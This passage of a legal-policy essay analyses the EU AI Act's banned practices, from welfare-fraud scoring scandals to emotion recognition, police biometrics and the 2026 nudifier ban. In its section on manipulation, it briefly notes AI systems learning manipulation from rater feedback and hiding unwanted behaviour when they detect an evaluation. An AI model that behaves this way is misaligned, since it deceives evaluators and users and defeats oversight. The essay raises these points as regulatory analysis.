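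The Commission's Guidelines match Genicot's reading on several points, including that the score may come from another organisation. This is not independent confirmation, because he sent a draft of his article to the Commission's AI Office in August 2024 and reports that the Guidelines reproduce some of his statements directly. But the Commission treats "personality characteristics" as essentially the same as "personal characteristics", while he considers "personal characteristics" much broader.

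### A standard presented as a ban

Genicot considers the ban on social scoring absolute because, unlike Article 22, it has no exceptions. The ban is absolute in form, but its tests of justification and relevance allow many of the arguments that an exception would.

Article 5(1)(c) is mainly a standard presented as a ban. Only its limit to natural persons is close to a bright-line rule. Whether a program counts as AI is less clear than it first appears, and the conditions that usually decide a case are standards. Genicot is right that this makes the article potentially useful against scores that companies and authorities already use, especially when somebody uses a score outside its original setting. The critics of the wording are also right that a careful company or authority may not know beforehand whether its scoring is banned, even though violations carry the highest fines in the Act.

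The uncertainty also affects the people being scored, who have to find out which data went into a score before they can complain that some of it was unrelated. The Future of Privacy Forum points to another Court of Justice ruling that helps with this, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under the GDPR, a person affected by an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind the score. But that right applies to automated decisions, so someone whose score merely influenced an official may find it harder to get an explanation.

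## Where Europe's own scoring did harm

While European politicians warned about Chinese scores, tax and welfare agencies in several European countries were scoring their own residents for fraud risk. Such a score estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong or dishonest, usually by comparing the claimant with other people. Officials then investigate the highest scorers.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which reviews a decade of research on these systems, distinguishes a risk score from a factual check. A factual check might find that an employer reported a higher salary than the claimant did, which gives the agency evidence about that claimant. A risk score is a likelihood calculated from how similar people have behaved.

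### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents may have to return money. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a model that scored applications for the risk of errors and fraud.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines this model. It used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. The model was self-learning, so it could change how it worked without new instructions from a programmer, and it came to focus on lower-income households. Officials investigated the people it selected but could not see what had raised their scores. The tax authority suspended the benefit as soon as someone was selected.

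Under the rules, parents who had forgotten a signature or paid their own contribution late might then have to return large sums at once. The tax authority refused to explain what was wrong with their claims. It also had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some could no longer pay their rent or mortgage and lost their homes, and some couples divorced. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and announced a fixed sum in compensation. Amnesty International criticised this compensation for offering no redress for discrimination.

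The model did not cause all of this harm, and Amnesty International does not claim that it did. An unbiased model would still have sent some parents into a system that demanded large repayments over a missing signature.

### The fraud register, SyRI and student grants

The Dutch tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, known as FSV, with information from its own systems, other public bodies and third parties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority found the register unlawful because it lacked a legal basis and a sufficiently defined purpose. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, later held that a person on the register could go to court to challenge the finance ministry's refusal to compensate them.

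SyRI was a separate system that linked data from several public bodies to find benefit, tax and labour law fraud. The law let it use 17 categories of data, including work, property, debts, education and health insurance. The Hague District Court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that would not qualify (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

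A processing agency replaced people's names with codes and compared their records with a list of risk indicators. Each indicator was worth points, and rarer indicators were worth more. If the total passed a fixed threshold, the agency restored the name and sent the file to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether to report the person for investigation. Nobody had to tell the person, although the report could stay in a register for two years.

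The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, including parts of Rotterdam and Haarlem. Campaigners argued that this was circular, because officials who search mainly in poor districts will find more irregularities there and take them as proof that the districts are a problem.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The government kept the indicators and the model secret, so neither the residents nor the judges could check whether the scores were valid or whether they were biased against poor people and immigrants. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and held that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves.

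Another Dutch system selected students for checks on whether they lived away from home, a condition of receiving a higher grant. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection*, the student finance agency DUO used the system from 2012 to 2023, and it discriminated by race and socioeconomic status. *Commission*, an article in the Delft University publication Delta, reports that the government apologised, repaid fines and compensated the students.

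### The French family benefits agency

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored claimants from zero to one since 2010, and a higher score makes an investigation more likely. The scoring reaches about 32 million people, who live in households that receive one of the agency's benefits, though this doesn't mean it has harmed all of them.

In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of several versions of the algorithm. Low income, unemployment, living in a deprived neighbourhood, spending much of one's income on rent and having a job while disabled all raised the score.

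Amnesty International, La Quadrature du Net and 13 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court in October 2024 to stop the scoring, and ten more later joined them. In December 2025 the claimants gave the court an internal CNAF study from that year. Amnesty International describes the study as an acknowledgement of discriminatory effects, but it is a party to the case. CNAF published the code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026. Amnesty International had reported no ruling by June 2026.

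### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, had used machine learning to select claims for fraud checks since at least 2013. In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* revealed that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. Amnesty International, which supported the investigation, names these groups in its summary but does not say how large the differences were.

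The government did not intervene at first. In a parliamentary answer of 5 February 2025 (Sveriges riksdag, 2025), the responsible minister assumed that the agency was applying the law correctly. The minister also said that the AI Act would begin to apply in August 2026, although its ban on social scoring had already taken effect on 2 February 2025.

In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into how Försäkringskassan selected recipients of temporary parental benefit for checks. The agency stopped using its selection model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* then closed the case, so the inquiry ended the practice without a ruling that it was illegal. The agency still uses data-driven methods for various checks, according to its *Öka förmågan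 att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*.

Denmark's payment authority, Udbetaling Danmark, combines records on millions of residents, including their citizenship, birthplace, family, housing, income and health. Amnesty International examined four of the authority's 60 algorithms in 2024, according to Samaa TV's *Denmark's AI-driven welfare system risks discrimination over surveillance*. One of the four, Model Abroad, uses nationality in its search for people who claim benefits while living in another country.

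Scottish Legal News' *Denmark* reports Amnesty International's conclusion that the authority risks discriminating against disabled people, people on low incomes, migrants and racial minorities. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish finding, which concerned the people the model had actually selected. Removing nationality from the data might not solve the problem. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from a Dutch research institute, points out that an algorithm can disadvantage people with a migration background without having that information.

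### Banned scoring or lawful fraud control

The European Commission based several examples of prohibited scoring in its Guidelines on these cases:

- A tax authority profiles recipients of child benefit by low income, dual nationality and social behaviour, then stops payments and demands the money back.
- A welfare agency predicts fraud with household allowances from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social media.
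- An authority looks for fraud with student housing grants by considering internet connections, family status or level of education.

Under the Guidelines, fraud detection is not prohibited in itself, and an agency may score people on lawfully collected data that is "relevant for the allocation of the benefits". An agency can therefore argue that its system is lawful fraud control and belongs in the high-risk category, where it may continue with safeguards. The European Commission adds that meeting the high-risk duties may help keep a system outside the ban, although lawmakers have postponed most of those duties.

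The French algorithm repeatedly scores people on their personal characteristics. Assuming that it counts as AI, the extra investigations that high scorers face are enough for "unfavourable treatment" under the Guidelines. An opponent would argue that CNAF treats poverty and disability as grounds for suspicion. CNAF could reply that it needs details of income, rent and household to calculate benefits and has a duty to check them.

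The answer depends mainly on whether CNAF needs each piece of data to decide what a household is entitled to. Income and rent probably pass this test. Using the fact that a household lives in a deprived neighbourhood is harder to defend if the address doesn't affect the benefit and only helps to predict errors. Since CNAF has published its code, a judge could check the variables one by one.

This test favours the agencies. Income is relevant to almost every benefit for poor people, so an agency can justify collecting it and then count a low income as a warning sign. An opponent would then have to show that the resulting treatment is unjustified or disproportionate. A letter asking for a payslip might be acceptable, but stopping a family's payments because of a score probably would not be.

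The Dutch childcare model would be easier to ban, partly because it was self-learning. Citizenship was also irrelevant to the benefit, since parents qualified if they lived legally in the country and worked or studied. The suspension of payments would strengthen the case for a ban.

SyRI would be a harder case, even though it used a much wider range of data, because it might not be an AI system. The Hague District Court saw no sign that the government was using deep learning or data mining, though the law left room for both. The government described a simple decision tree with points and a threshold. If officials had set all of these by hand, the ban would probably not apply, as is probably true of Rongcheng's early points programme.

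### The demand for a wider ban

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch, La Quadrature du Net and EDRi tried to remove this uncertainty by asking lawmakers to state that the ban covered scores relating to education, employment, housing, public benefits, health and socio-economic situation. They made the request in Human Rights Watch's *Proposed amendments to the proposal for an EU AI Act* (2023), citing the French algorithm, SyRI and an Austrian system that influenced unemployed people's access to job support.

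The groups thought high-risk status was inadequate because procedural safeguards could not repair the harm from mass data collection and discriminatory profiling. The final Act does not contain their list.

Their proposal would have prohibited social scoring "in all circumstances" but left credit scores such as SCHUFA's in the high-risk layer. They described those scores as drawing on information plausibly connected to a person's finances. This distinction is weak because a benefits agency could make the same argument about income and rent.

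Amnesty International USA's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) calls for a ban on all risk profiling by public authorities in law enforcement, social security and migration. Agencies could still compare a claimant's stated income with the employer's records. The ban would be easier to apply than a test of relevance, but it would also prohibit a profile that helped inspectors and harmed nobody.

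### Why agencies want risk scores

Agencies have too few inspectors to examine every claim closely, and politicians press them to stop fraud. In the SyRI case, the Dutch government estimated social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between 500 million and one billion euros. If inspectors use a score to find the claims most likely to be wrong, they recover more money and trouble fewer honest people.

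Supporters also argue that an algorithm is more consistent than an official's hunch. Human selection can be unfair. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled that border police may not use skin colour as a basis for identity checks. But a model trained on past investigations can learn the habits of the officials who chose whom to investigate.

Random checks avoid both problems. In May 2026, the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body created partly because of the childcare scandal, recommended them when it called for a halt to data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's inquiry, said in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that nobody had convincingly shown profiling to be effective and that research found random sampling at least as good.

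That is unlikely to hold for every benefit, since inspections guided by a score that predicts errors well should find more errors per inspection than random ones. An agency could test this by checking some claims at random and comparing the results with those for claims the model flagged. The random checks would also show whether the model was singling out groups that made no more mistakes than others.

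The commission conceded that a halt would seriously affect public agencies, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026) reports that later that month the home affairs minister refused parliament's request to make even the commission's self-assessment test for discrimination compulsory.

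### A ban modelled on a different harm

Under the imagined Chinese score, people would be punished in one area of life for their behaviour in another. The ban's clause on unrelated contexts fits that kind of scoring. It works less well against an agency that uses benefit records to decide which claimants to suspect. In the European cases, much of the harm came from secrecy, suspicion of whole groups and severe penalties for small mistakes.

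Lawmakers knew about SyRI, and the childcare scandal had been public since 2018. If they had started from those cases, they might have asked whether claimants could see the reasons for a score, who had to prove fraud, and whether payments could stop before anyone had investigated.

The broad wording still has some value, because it allowed the European Commission to later include the Dutch and French cases in its Guidelines. But those examples do not bind a court, and the decisions against SyRI and the tax authority's register were based on privacy and data protection law. A rule against suspending benefits before an investigation would have protected Dutch parents whether a self-learning model, a points system or an official had selected their files.

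## How the other European bans are worded

Most disputes about the social scoring ban will be about how to apply standards such as "disproportionate". Several of the other bans of 2024 are closer to bright-line rules. For example, an inspector can examine a company's software to find out whether the company gathered faces from the internet indiscriminately. To decide whether a chatbot did "significant harm", however, the inspector has to judge how it affected someone's mind and how serious the result was.

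Both sides in such disputes can cite the Guidelines. The European Commission writes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the highest fines. But it recommends a "comprehensive approach" to harm from manipulation that includes indirect and systemic effects.

### Manipulation and deception

Lawmakers feared AI systems that influence people so covertly or strongly that those people no longer make their own decisions. In 2021 the Commission could not describe any European victim of such a product. Its Guidelines now cite research on AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) and give the example of an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The research and the example make the danger more concrete, but they don't show how common the harm is or how often a manipulative technique causes it.

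The ban applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

Under the Commission's reading of "purposefully", the ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate. A system may learn manipulation from its training data, or because manipulative answers earn better ratings from the people who train it. The Commission also counts an AI system as deceptive if it detects an evaluation and suspends its unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ends.

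To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider its severity, scale and duration, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the victims are. Death, serious injury and the destruction of property qualify, while bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not. The Commission sets no monetary threshold for financial harm and no clinical threshold for psychological harm, which may build up slowly.

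Whether the ban covers a chatbot depends on the provider's precautions as well as on what the chatbot tells people. A well-being chatbot falls just inside the ban if it pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water, some of them can be expected to obey and have a heart attack, and the provider has taken no suitable precautions. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may fall just outside if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health and elections.

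### Exploiting vulnerable people

The ban on exploiting vulnerability addresses the fear that AI will find and exploit the weaknesses of people who can't easily defend themselves. The original evidence was an experiment with children and robots, along with general guidance on children and AI. The European Commission has since added a meta-analysis of adolescents' social media use and depressive symptoms, and a report by the EU's insurance authority on pricing that disadvantages poorer customers. Both concern real problems, but neither isolates the effect of an AI system that exploits a weakness.

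The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Debt, temporary unemployment and migration status can count, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still break the ban on manipulation. Nobody has to prove that the system impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision, because the law treats these groups as already less able to resist. The requirement of significant harm still applies.

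The ban covers a lender that uses an algorithm to advertise predatory loans to desperate people in poor postcodes and causes them significant financial harm. It does not cover a company that selects customers by phone brand, city size and travel habits. These details may also reveal something about income, but the Commission does not think they identify people in a specific vulnerable situation. A company can also come within the ban if it discovers that its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people, knows that serious harm is likely, and fails to correct the system.

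### Predicting who will commit a crime

Under the Act's preamble, the authorities should judge people on what they have actually done. The fear is that police will treat someone as a suspect because of what similar people did in the past.

Police forces were already using prediction software when lawmakers wrote the ban. The European Commission warns that historical crime data may reinforce bias and that a model can overlook important facts about an individual, and it refers to work by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on biased algorithms. Two of the systems it mentions, the Dutch CAS and Precobs in Germany and Switzerland, forecast where crime will occur, not who will commit it, and the ban does not cover such systems. The Commission also sees benefits for police with few resources, and cites a Dutch validation study of OxRec, a tool that predicts violent reoffending by prisoners and people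 on probation.

The main qualifying condition is "solely". The ban applies only when a prediction is based on nothing more than profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples include nationality, birthplace, number of children and level of debt. In the GDPR's older ban on automated decisions, "solely" instead concerns whether a human took part.

Profiling is a broad term that covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including behaviour, location and movements. Police who apply a general profile of terrorists to one individual are also profiling that individual. Nearly every computer forecast about a particular person could therefore count as profiling, so disputes will usually be about what else the police relied on.

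The Act exempts a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the AI must support that assessment and not make it. But the wording does not specify how much the facts must contribute to the assessment. Suppose an officer has one witness report and a score based on 50 personal details. The police can argue that the officer's assessment was based on the report and only supported by the score, while the suspect can argue that it was based mostly on the score.

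The Bundesnetzagentur's example of a banned system is one that predicts riots or terrorism from people's facial features, without a human assessment of verifiable facts. The ban does not cover a system that forecasts which streets will have burglaries, although such a system may lead officers to stop more people who live there. It also does not cover predictions about companies or administrative offences. It can apply to private firms, such as a bank that must assess customers' criminal risk under money-laundering law.

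### Collecting faces without a target

The ban on untargeted scraping is meant to stop companies and authorities from building databases of faces by automatically collecting images from websites or security cameras. People can't stay anonymous in public if a stranger can photograph them and find their name in such a database.

The evidence was good when lawmakers added the ban in 2023 and has since improved. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Italian and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview AI 20 million euros in 2022 for practices related to face recognition, and the Dutch authority fined it 30 million in 2024. These decisions show that the practice exists and was already illegal under data protection law, so the new ban mainly removes the need to weigh it against the interests of a company or police force.

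"Untargeted" means the software collects as much as it can without looking for particular people or groups. The Bundesnetzagentur compares such software to a vacuum cleaner. The ban applies whether or not the software respects websites' requests not to copy their content, and whether or not people published the pictures themselves. It also covers databases that have other purposes, as long as they can be used for face recognition.

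The ban covers a tool that extracts faces indiscriminately from several social networks to build a database of billions of images. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives another banned example, a company that collects millions of social media photos to train face recognition models. The ban does not apply if a company collects the same photos in the same way to train a model that generates faces of fictitious people, though data protection and copyright law still might.

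Collecting images of specific people for a police investigation also falls outside the ban, as does untargeted collection of voice samples. The most important omission is that the clause covers creating and expanding databases but, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, apparently not using one built before the ban. The Forum thinks the stricter EU data protection rules for police would lead to much the same result, though it is less sure about databases built outside the EU.

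### Reading emotions at work and in education

An employer who uses AI to read emotions can harm employees even when the software is right, because it may reveal something they may have wanted to keep private. When the software is wrong, an employee may lose a bonus for anger they never felt. Only the risk of error depends on the science of emotion, but lawmakers emphasized that science.

Recital 44 of the Act notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does so differently at different times. It criticises emotion recognition for limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Psychologists use these terms for different questions:

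- Reliability: how often do people who feel angry make the expected angry face?
- Specificity: how often does that face mean anger and not, for instance, concentration?
- Generalisability: do the answers hold for other cultures, ages and situations?

Software needs to do well on all of them. Suppose that 10 out of 100 call-centre agents are angry. Three of the angry agents scowl, and nine of the other 90 scowl because they are concentrating. Software that identifies every scowl correctly and interprets it as anger will flag 12 people, only three of whom are angry, and miss the other seven angry agents.

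The best-known review of the research, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), uses the same criteria. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues examined studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also express the same emotion in many other ways, and the same facial movement can express several emotions or none. They concluded that nobody can confidently infer an emotion from facial movements alone.

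In a 2021 meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined studies that compared people's emotions with their facial expressions. On average, people who felt an emotion showed the full expression predicted by the classic theory about 13% of the time. Including partial expressions raised the figure to about 23%. The predicted expression appeared most often for disgust and least often for surprise.

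Other work gives more support to the idea that expressions have shared meanings. Also in 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* reported that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations, such as weddings or firework displays, across the world. This is evidence against the view that expressions are arbitrary. But the study describes averages over millions of clips and did not measure what the people in them felt, so it does not show that an employer can tell how a particular employee feels at a given moment.

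Systems that combine the face with voice, wording and context may do better than those that use only the face, so the facial research is not conclusive for every product. Still, the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion AI Will Not Fix the Workplace* describes whether the technology measures emotions at all as contested, and argues that it often worsens the problems it is supposed to solve. Better accuracy would also make the surveillance more intrusive.

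In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in voices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and held that employees' subordinate position required separate consideration. This one case shows that the fear had some basis, but not how widespread the practice is.

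### What counts as an emotion, a workplace and a safety reason

The text of the ban mentions only AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person". The Commission's Guidelines limit this to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or physical behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), another law firm's summary, notes that the ban therefore does not cover software that judges the tone of a written text. The ban stops an employer from using AI to infer anger from how hard and fast an employee types an email, but it does not cover inferring anger from the email's words.

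The ban does not cover detecting pain or fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states rather than emotions. A system may also detect that someone is smiling or whispering, as long as it doesn't infer that they are happy or afraid. The Act does not mention moods. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both emotions and intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the wording seems to leave intentions out. The Forum's example is software that analyzes an employee's face in video calls to predict whether they will resign. It is also unclear whether the ban covers tools that can detect emotions but have another main purpose, such as transcribing meetings.

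The Commission interprets "workplace" and "education" broadly. The workplace includes virtual workplaces and recruitment, and HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* says it also includes probation periods. Education includes admissions and has no age limit.

By contrast, the Commission wants the exception for medical or safety reasons to be read narrowly. A therapeutic system must be an approved medical device, so an employer can't justify general monitoring for stress or burnout as healthcare. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The employer may not use the data for anything else.

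This exception is hard to reconcile with the preamble's doubts about the science. If software can't reliably recognise fear, using it for safety won't make it reliable. Approval as a medical device gives some assurance for therapeutic systems, but the ban itself sets no accuracy requirement for safety systems. Those systems still have to comply with data protection and employment law.

### Why employees but not customers

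The ban prohibits a call centre from using voice recognition to detect anger in its employees, but not in the customers they are talking to. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives other examples of permitted uses, including chatbots that infer customers' emotions from their typing or voice messages.

The usual explanation is that employers have power over employees' pay, promotion and dismissal, so employees can't freely refuse to be monitored, while customers can hang up and go elsewhere. A wrong reading is also likely to harm an employee more than a customer, who might only get an unnecessary apology.

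But the software is no more accurate for customers than for employees, and some customers cannot leave. Someone who calls their insurer about a rejected claim, or the only water company in the area, may depend on that company almost as much as an employee depends on an employer. The Hungarian authority criticised Budapest Bank for analysing the emotions of both customers and employees.

Data protection law gives customers some protection, and the postponed high-risk duties should eventually add to it. The European Commission describes a hidden system that recognises when consumers are most likely to buy and then offers them products at higher prices. The Commission calls this manipulation, so Article 5(1)(a) could prohibit it, but only if it caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Paying a few euros more for a pair of shoes probably would not count as significant harm.

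The distinction is also hard to maintain in practice, because both voices are on the same call. The Commission's answer is to ensure that "no employees are being tracked and there are sufficient safeguards". Even then, a manager could judge agents by comparing how angry customers are after speaking to each one, although the software would have read only the customers' emotions.

The distinction therefore makes sense as a rule about power rather than bad science. If lawmakers had relied mainly on the science, they would have banned the technique for customers too, or required everyone to prove that it is accurate.

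### Sorting people by their bodies

Biometric categorisation software may classify people by their faces or voices without their knowledge, and others may then treat them worse because of a category that is wrong or should be private.

The evidence of actual harm was limited. The Bundesnetzagentur still explains the ban with a hypothetical example of a person who is denied a service because a system assigned them to an ethnic group. The example doesn't show how often companies or authorities deny services this way.

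The ban covers only systems that categorise people individually, so an estimate about a whole crowd falls outside it. It also applies only to the traits it names, such as race or sexuality. Age and gender are not among them, so an advertising screen may choose an advert according to a passer-by's apparent age. The Act also exempts categorisation that is a technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that lets shoppers see a product on their own face.

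The ban on biometric categorisation covers a social network that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photos to show them personalised adverts. The law firm Freshfields explains that a hospital may still sort medical images by skin or eye colour to improve diagnosis, because the ban allows the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data. Without such labels, developers would find it harder to check whether a diagnostic system works equally well on dark and light skin.

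### Nine language models read the same clause

The exception for labelling and filtering ends with the words "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear whether this is a separate exemption for the police or part of the exemption for lawfully acquired data.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, came across this ambiguity while studying how language models turn laws into formal logic. They gave nine models ten provisions of EU law, including Article 5 of the AI Act. Each model produced a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations, which gives a yes or no answer for any combination of facts.

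To compare the trees, Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the conditions that seemed to express the same legal idea. A solver, a program that searches for combinations of true and false values, then looked for every case in which two trees gave different answers. The researchers demonstrate the method on an invented rule about keeping personal data. One reader thinks a company must delete data if the storage period has expired *or* the person has asked for deletion. Another thinks *both* must be true. If *b* means that there is a legal basis, *p* that the period has expired and *e* that the person has asked for erasure, they allow storage under these formulas:

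- Reader A: *b* ∧ ¬(*p* ∨ *e*)
- Reader B: *b* ∧ ¬(*p* ∧ *e*)

They disagree exactly when there is a legal basis and only one of the two deletion conditions is true. The solver finds such minimal patterns automatically, and Claude Opus 4.6 turns some of them into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

In one story, an invented company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their facial geometry. The system does not label or filter lawfully acquired data. Four models' trees prohibited it (Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3), and another four allowed it (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5). The ninth model's tree did not contain the relevant disagreement. The trees that allowed the system exempted any police work, whereas those that prohibited it exempted police work only if it involved lawfully acquired data.

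People also disagree about the clause. Vernie and Grabmair report that the Commission treats police work as one example of a single exception, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading. The Bundesnetzagentur follows the Commission and describes the exception as covering labelling or filtering "including in the area of law enforcement". On the Commission's reading, the invented system is illegal because it neither labels nor filters.

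Across all ten provisions, the nine models produced 90 trees and 360 pairs. Of the 304 pairs with enough matching conditions to compare, about half gave the same answer in every case. Matching more of the conditions did not make disagreements rarer, as the correlation between the share matched and the number of disagreements was only 0.09. A single "or" can apparently lead two readers to apply a law differently even when they agree on nearly all its conditions.

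The study has considerable limits as evidence about the law. The models saw only the text of each article, without the preamble, the Guidelines or any case law, all of which a lawyer would consult. Nobody measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 had matched the conditions correctly or whether its stories faithfully represented the logic. The story about the police system mentions a medical purpose, which is irrelevant to this ban and seems to come from the exception for emotion recognition. Some disagreements were mistakes. In a consumer law case, for example, one model misread a rule about the burden of proof. The method also can't detect an error that all the models share.

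The 4–4 split is evidence that the clause permits two grammatical readings, and here the legal commentary supports that conclusion. The split does not mean that half of all judges would allow racial categorisation by police.

### Live identification by police

When police cameras compare every passer-by with a list of faces, people may feel constantly watched and stay away from demonstrations. Recital 32 of the Act adds that errors can affect people differently by age, ethnicity, sex or disability, and that a live system leaves little time to correct them. The Commission already had good evidence in 2021, including the court ruling against the South Wales Police.

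The ban covers only "real-time" identification, but this includes short delays, so that police can't escape it by waiting a few minutes.

The Bundesnetzagentur's example of a banned use is police using mobile cameras to scan a shopping centre for wanted people. The police may be allowed to use the same cameras to search for a particular abducted child. The other exceptions cover specific and imminent threats, including terrorist attacks, and suspects in certain crimes. A country must pass a law that meets the Act's conditions before its police can use any of these exceptions. Without one, they may not use live identification even to find the child.

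It is fairly easy to establish whether cameras were running live in a public place. The exceptions require more judgment, because someone has to decide whether a threat is imminent and whether the search is strictly necessary.

### Which bans have clear tests and good evidence

The table ranks the seven bans separately on how factual their tests are and how good the evidence of harm is. A test is factual if an inspector can mostly settle it by examining the system, its data and where it is used. The evidence is good if courts, regulators or researchers have documented the harm the ban addresses, not just a similar one. The rankings are rough, especially in the middle, and a low rank for evidence matters less for a ban that rests on a principle such as equality.

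| Ban | How factual the test is (1 = most) | What remains a matter of judgment | How good the evidence is (1 = best) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted scraping of faces | 1 | Where a targeted search ends | 2 | Fines in three countries |
| Live identification by police | 2 | Whether an exception is strictly necessary | 1 | Documented police use and a court ruling |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | 3 | Moods, intentions and safety reasons | 3 | Research on facial expressions, one regulator's decision |
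| Biometric categorisation | 4 | The scope of the police exception | 7 | Mainly arguments from rights |
| Crime prediction | 5 | What "solely" excludes | 4 | Known police tools and research on bias, partly about places |
| Exploiting vulnerability | 6 | Significant harm and which proxies count | 5 | Research on related harms to young and poor people |
| Manipulation | 7 | Significant harm, impaired decisions and lawful persuasion | 6 | Early research on AI companions |

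## The 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images

None of the eight bans of 2024 mentions software that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude. Such tools, often called nudifiers, had been spreading for years. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that even children can use them and points to repeated scandals, including one in Spain in 2023 over fake nude pictures of girls.

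The biggest scandal came in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, made large numbers of sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of people, including children, without their consent. A law against dedicated nudifiers would not have covered Grok, because it is a general chatbot.

### Less than a year from scandal to ban

The Parliament added the ban to a law that the Commission had proposed mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. According to Creatives Unite's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Ease AI Red Tape*, the liberal group Renew Europe did most to get the ban included. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits the scandal, angry regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the Parliament for the ban. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after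 McNamara-led push* says the effort was led by Michael McNamara, an Irish member and one of the Parliament's negotiators. He called AI-made intimate images "a systemic harm being industrialised by AI".

Lawmakers reached a political deal on 11 March 2026. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed provisionally around 7 May, as Tech Jack Solutions reported. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers approve nudifier app ban in AI omnibus package* (2026). The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and the two bans took effect on 2 December. The original bans began to apply nearly four years after the Commission proposed them.

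Making or sharing such images could already break criminal law, and the new ban adds a rule against the tools used to make them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

### How large the problem is

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published the day the ban took effect, reports that the ten most-visited nudifier websites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, according to the traffic analysis firm Similarweb. One person may account for many visits, and the figures don't measure how many pictures were made or how many victims there were.

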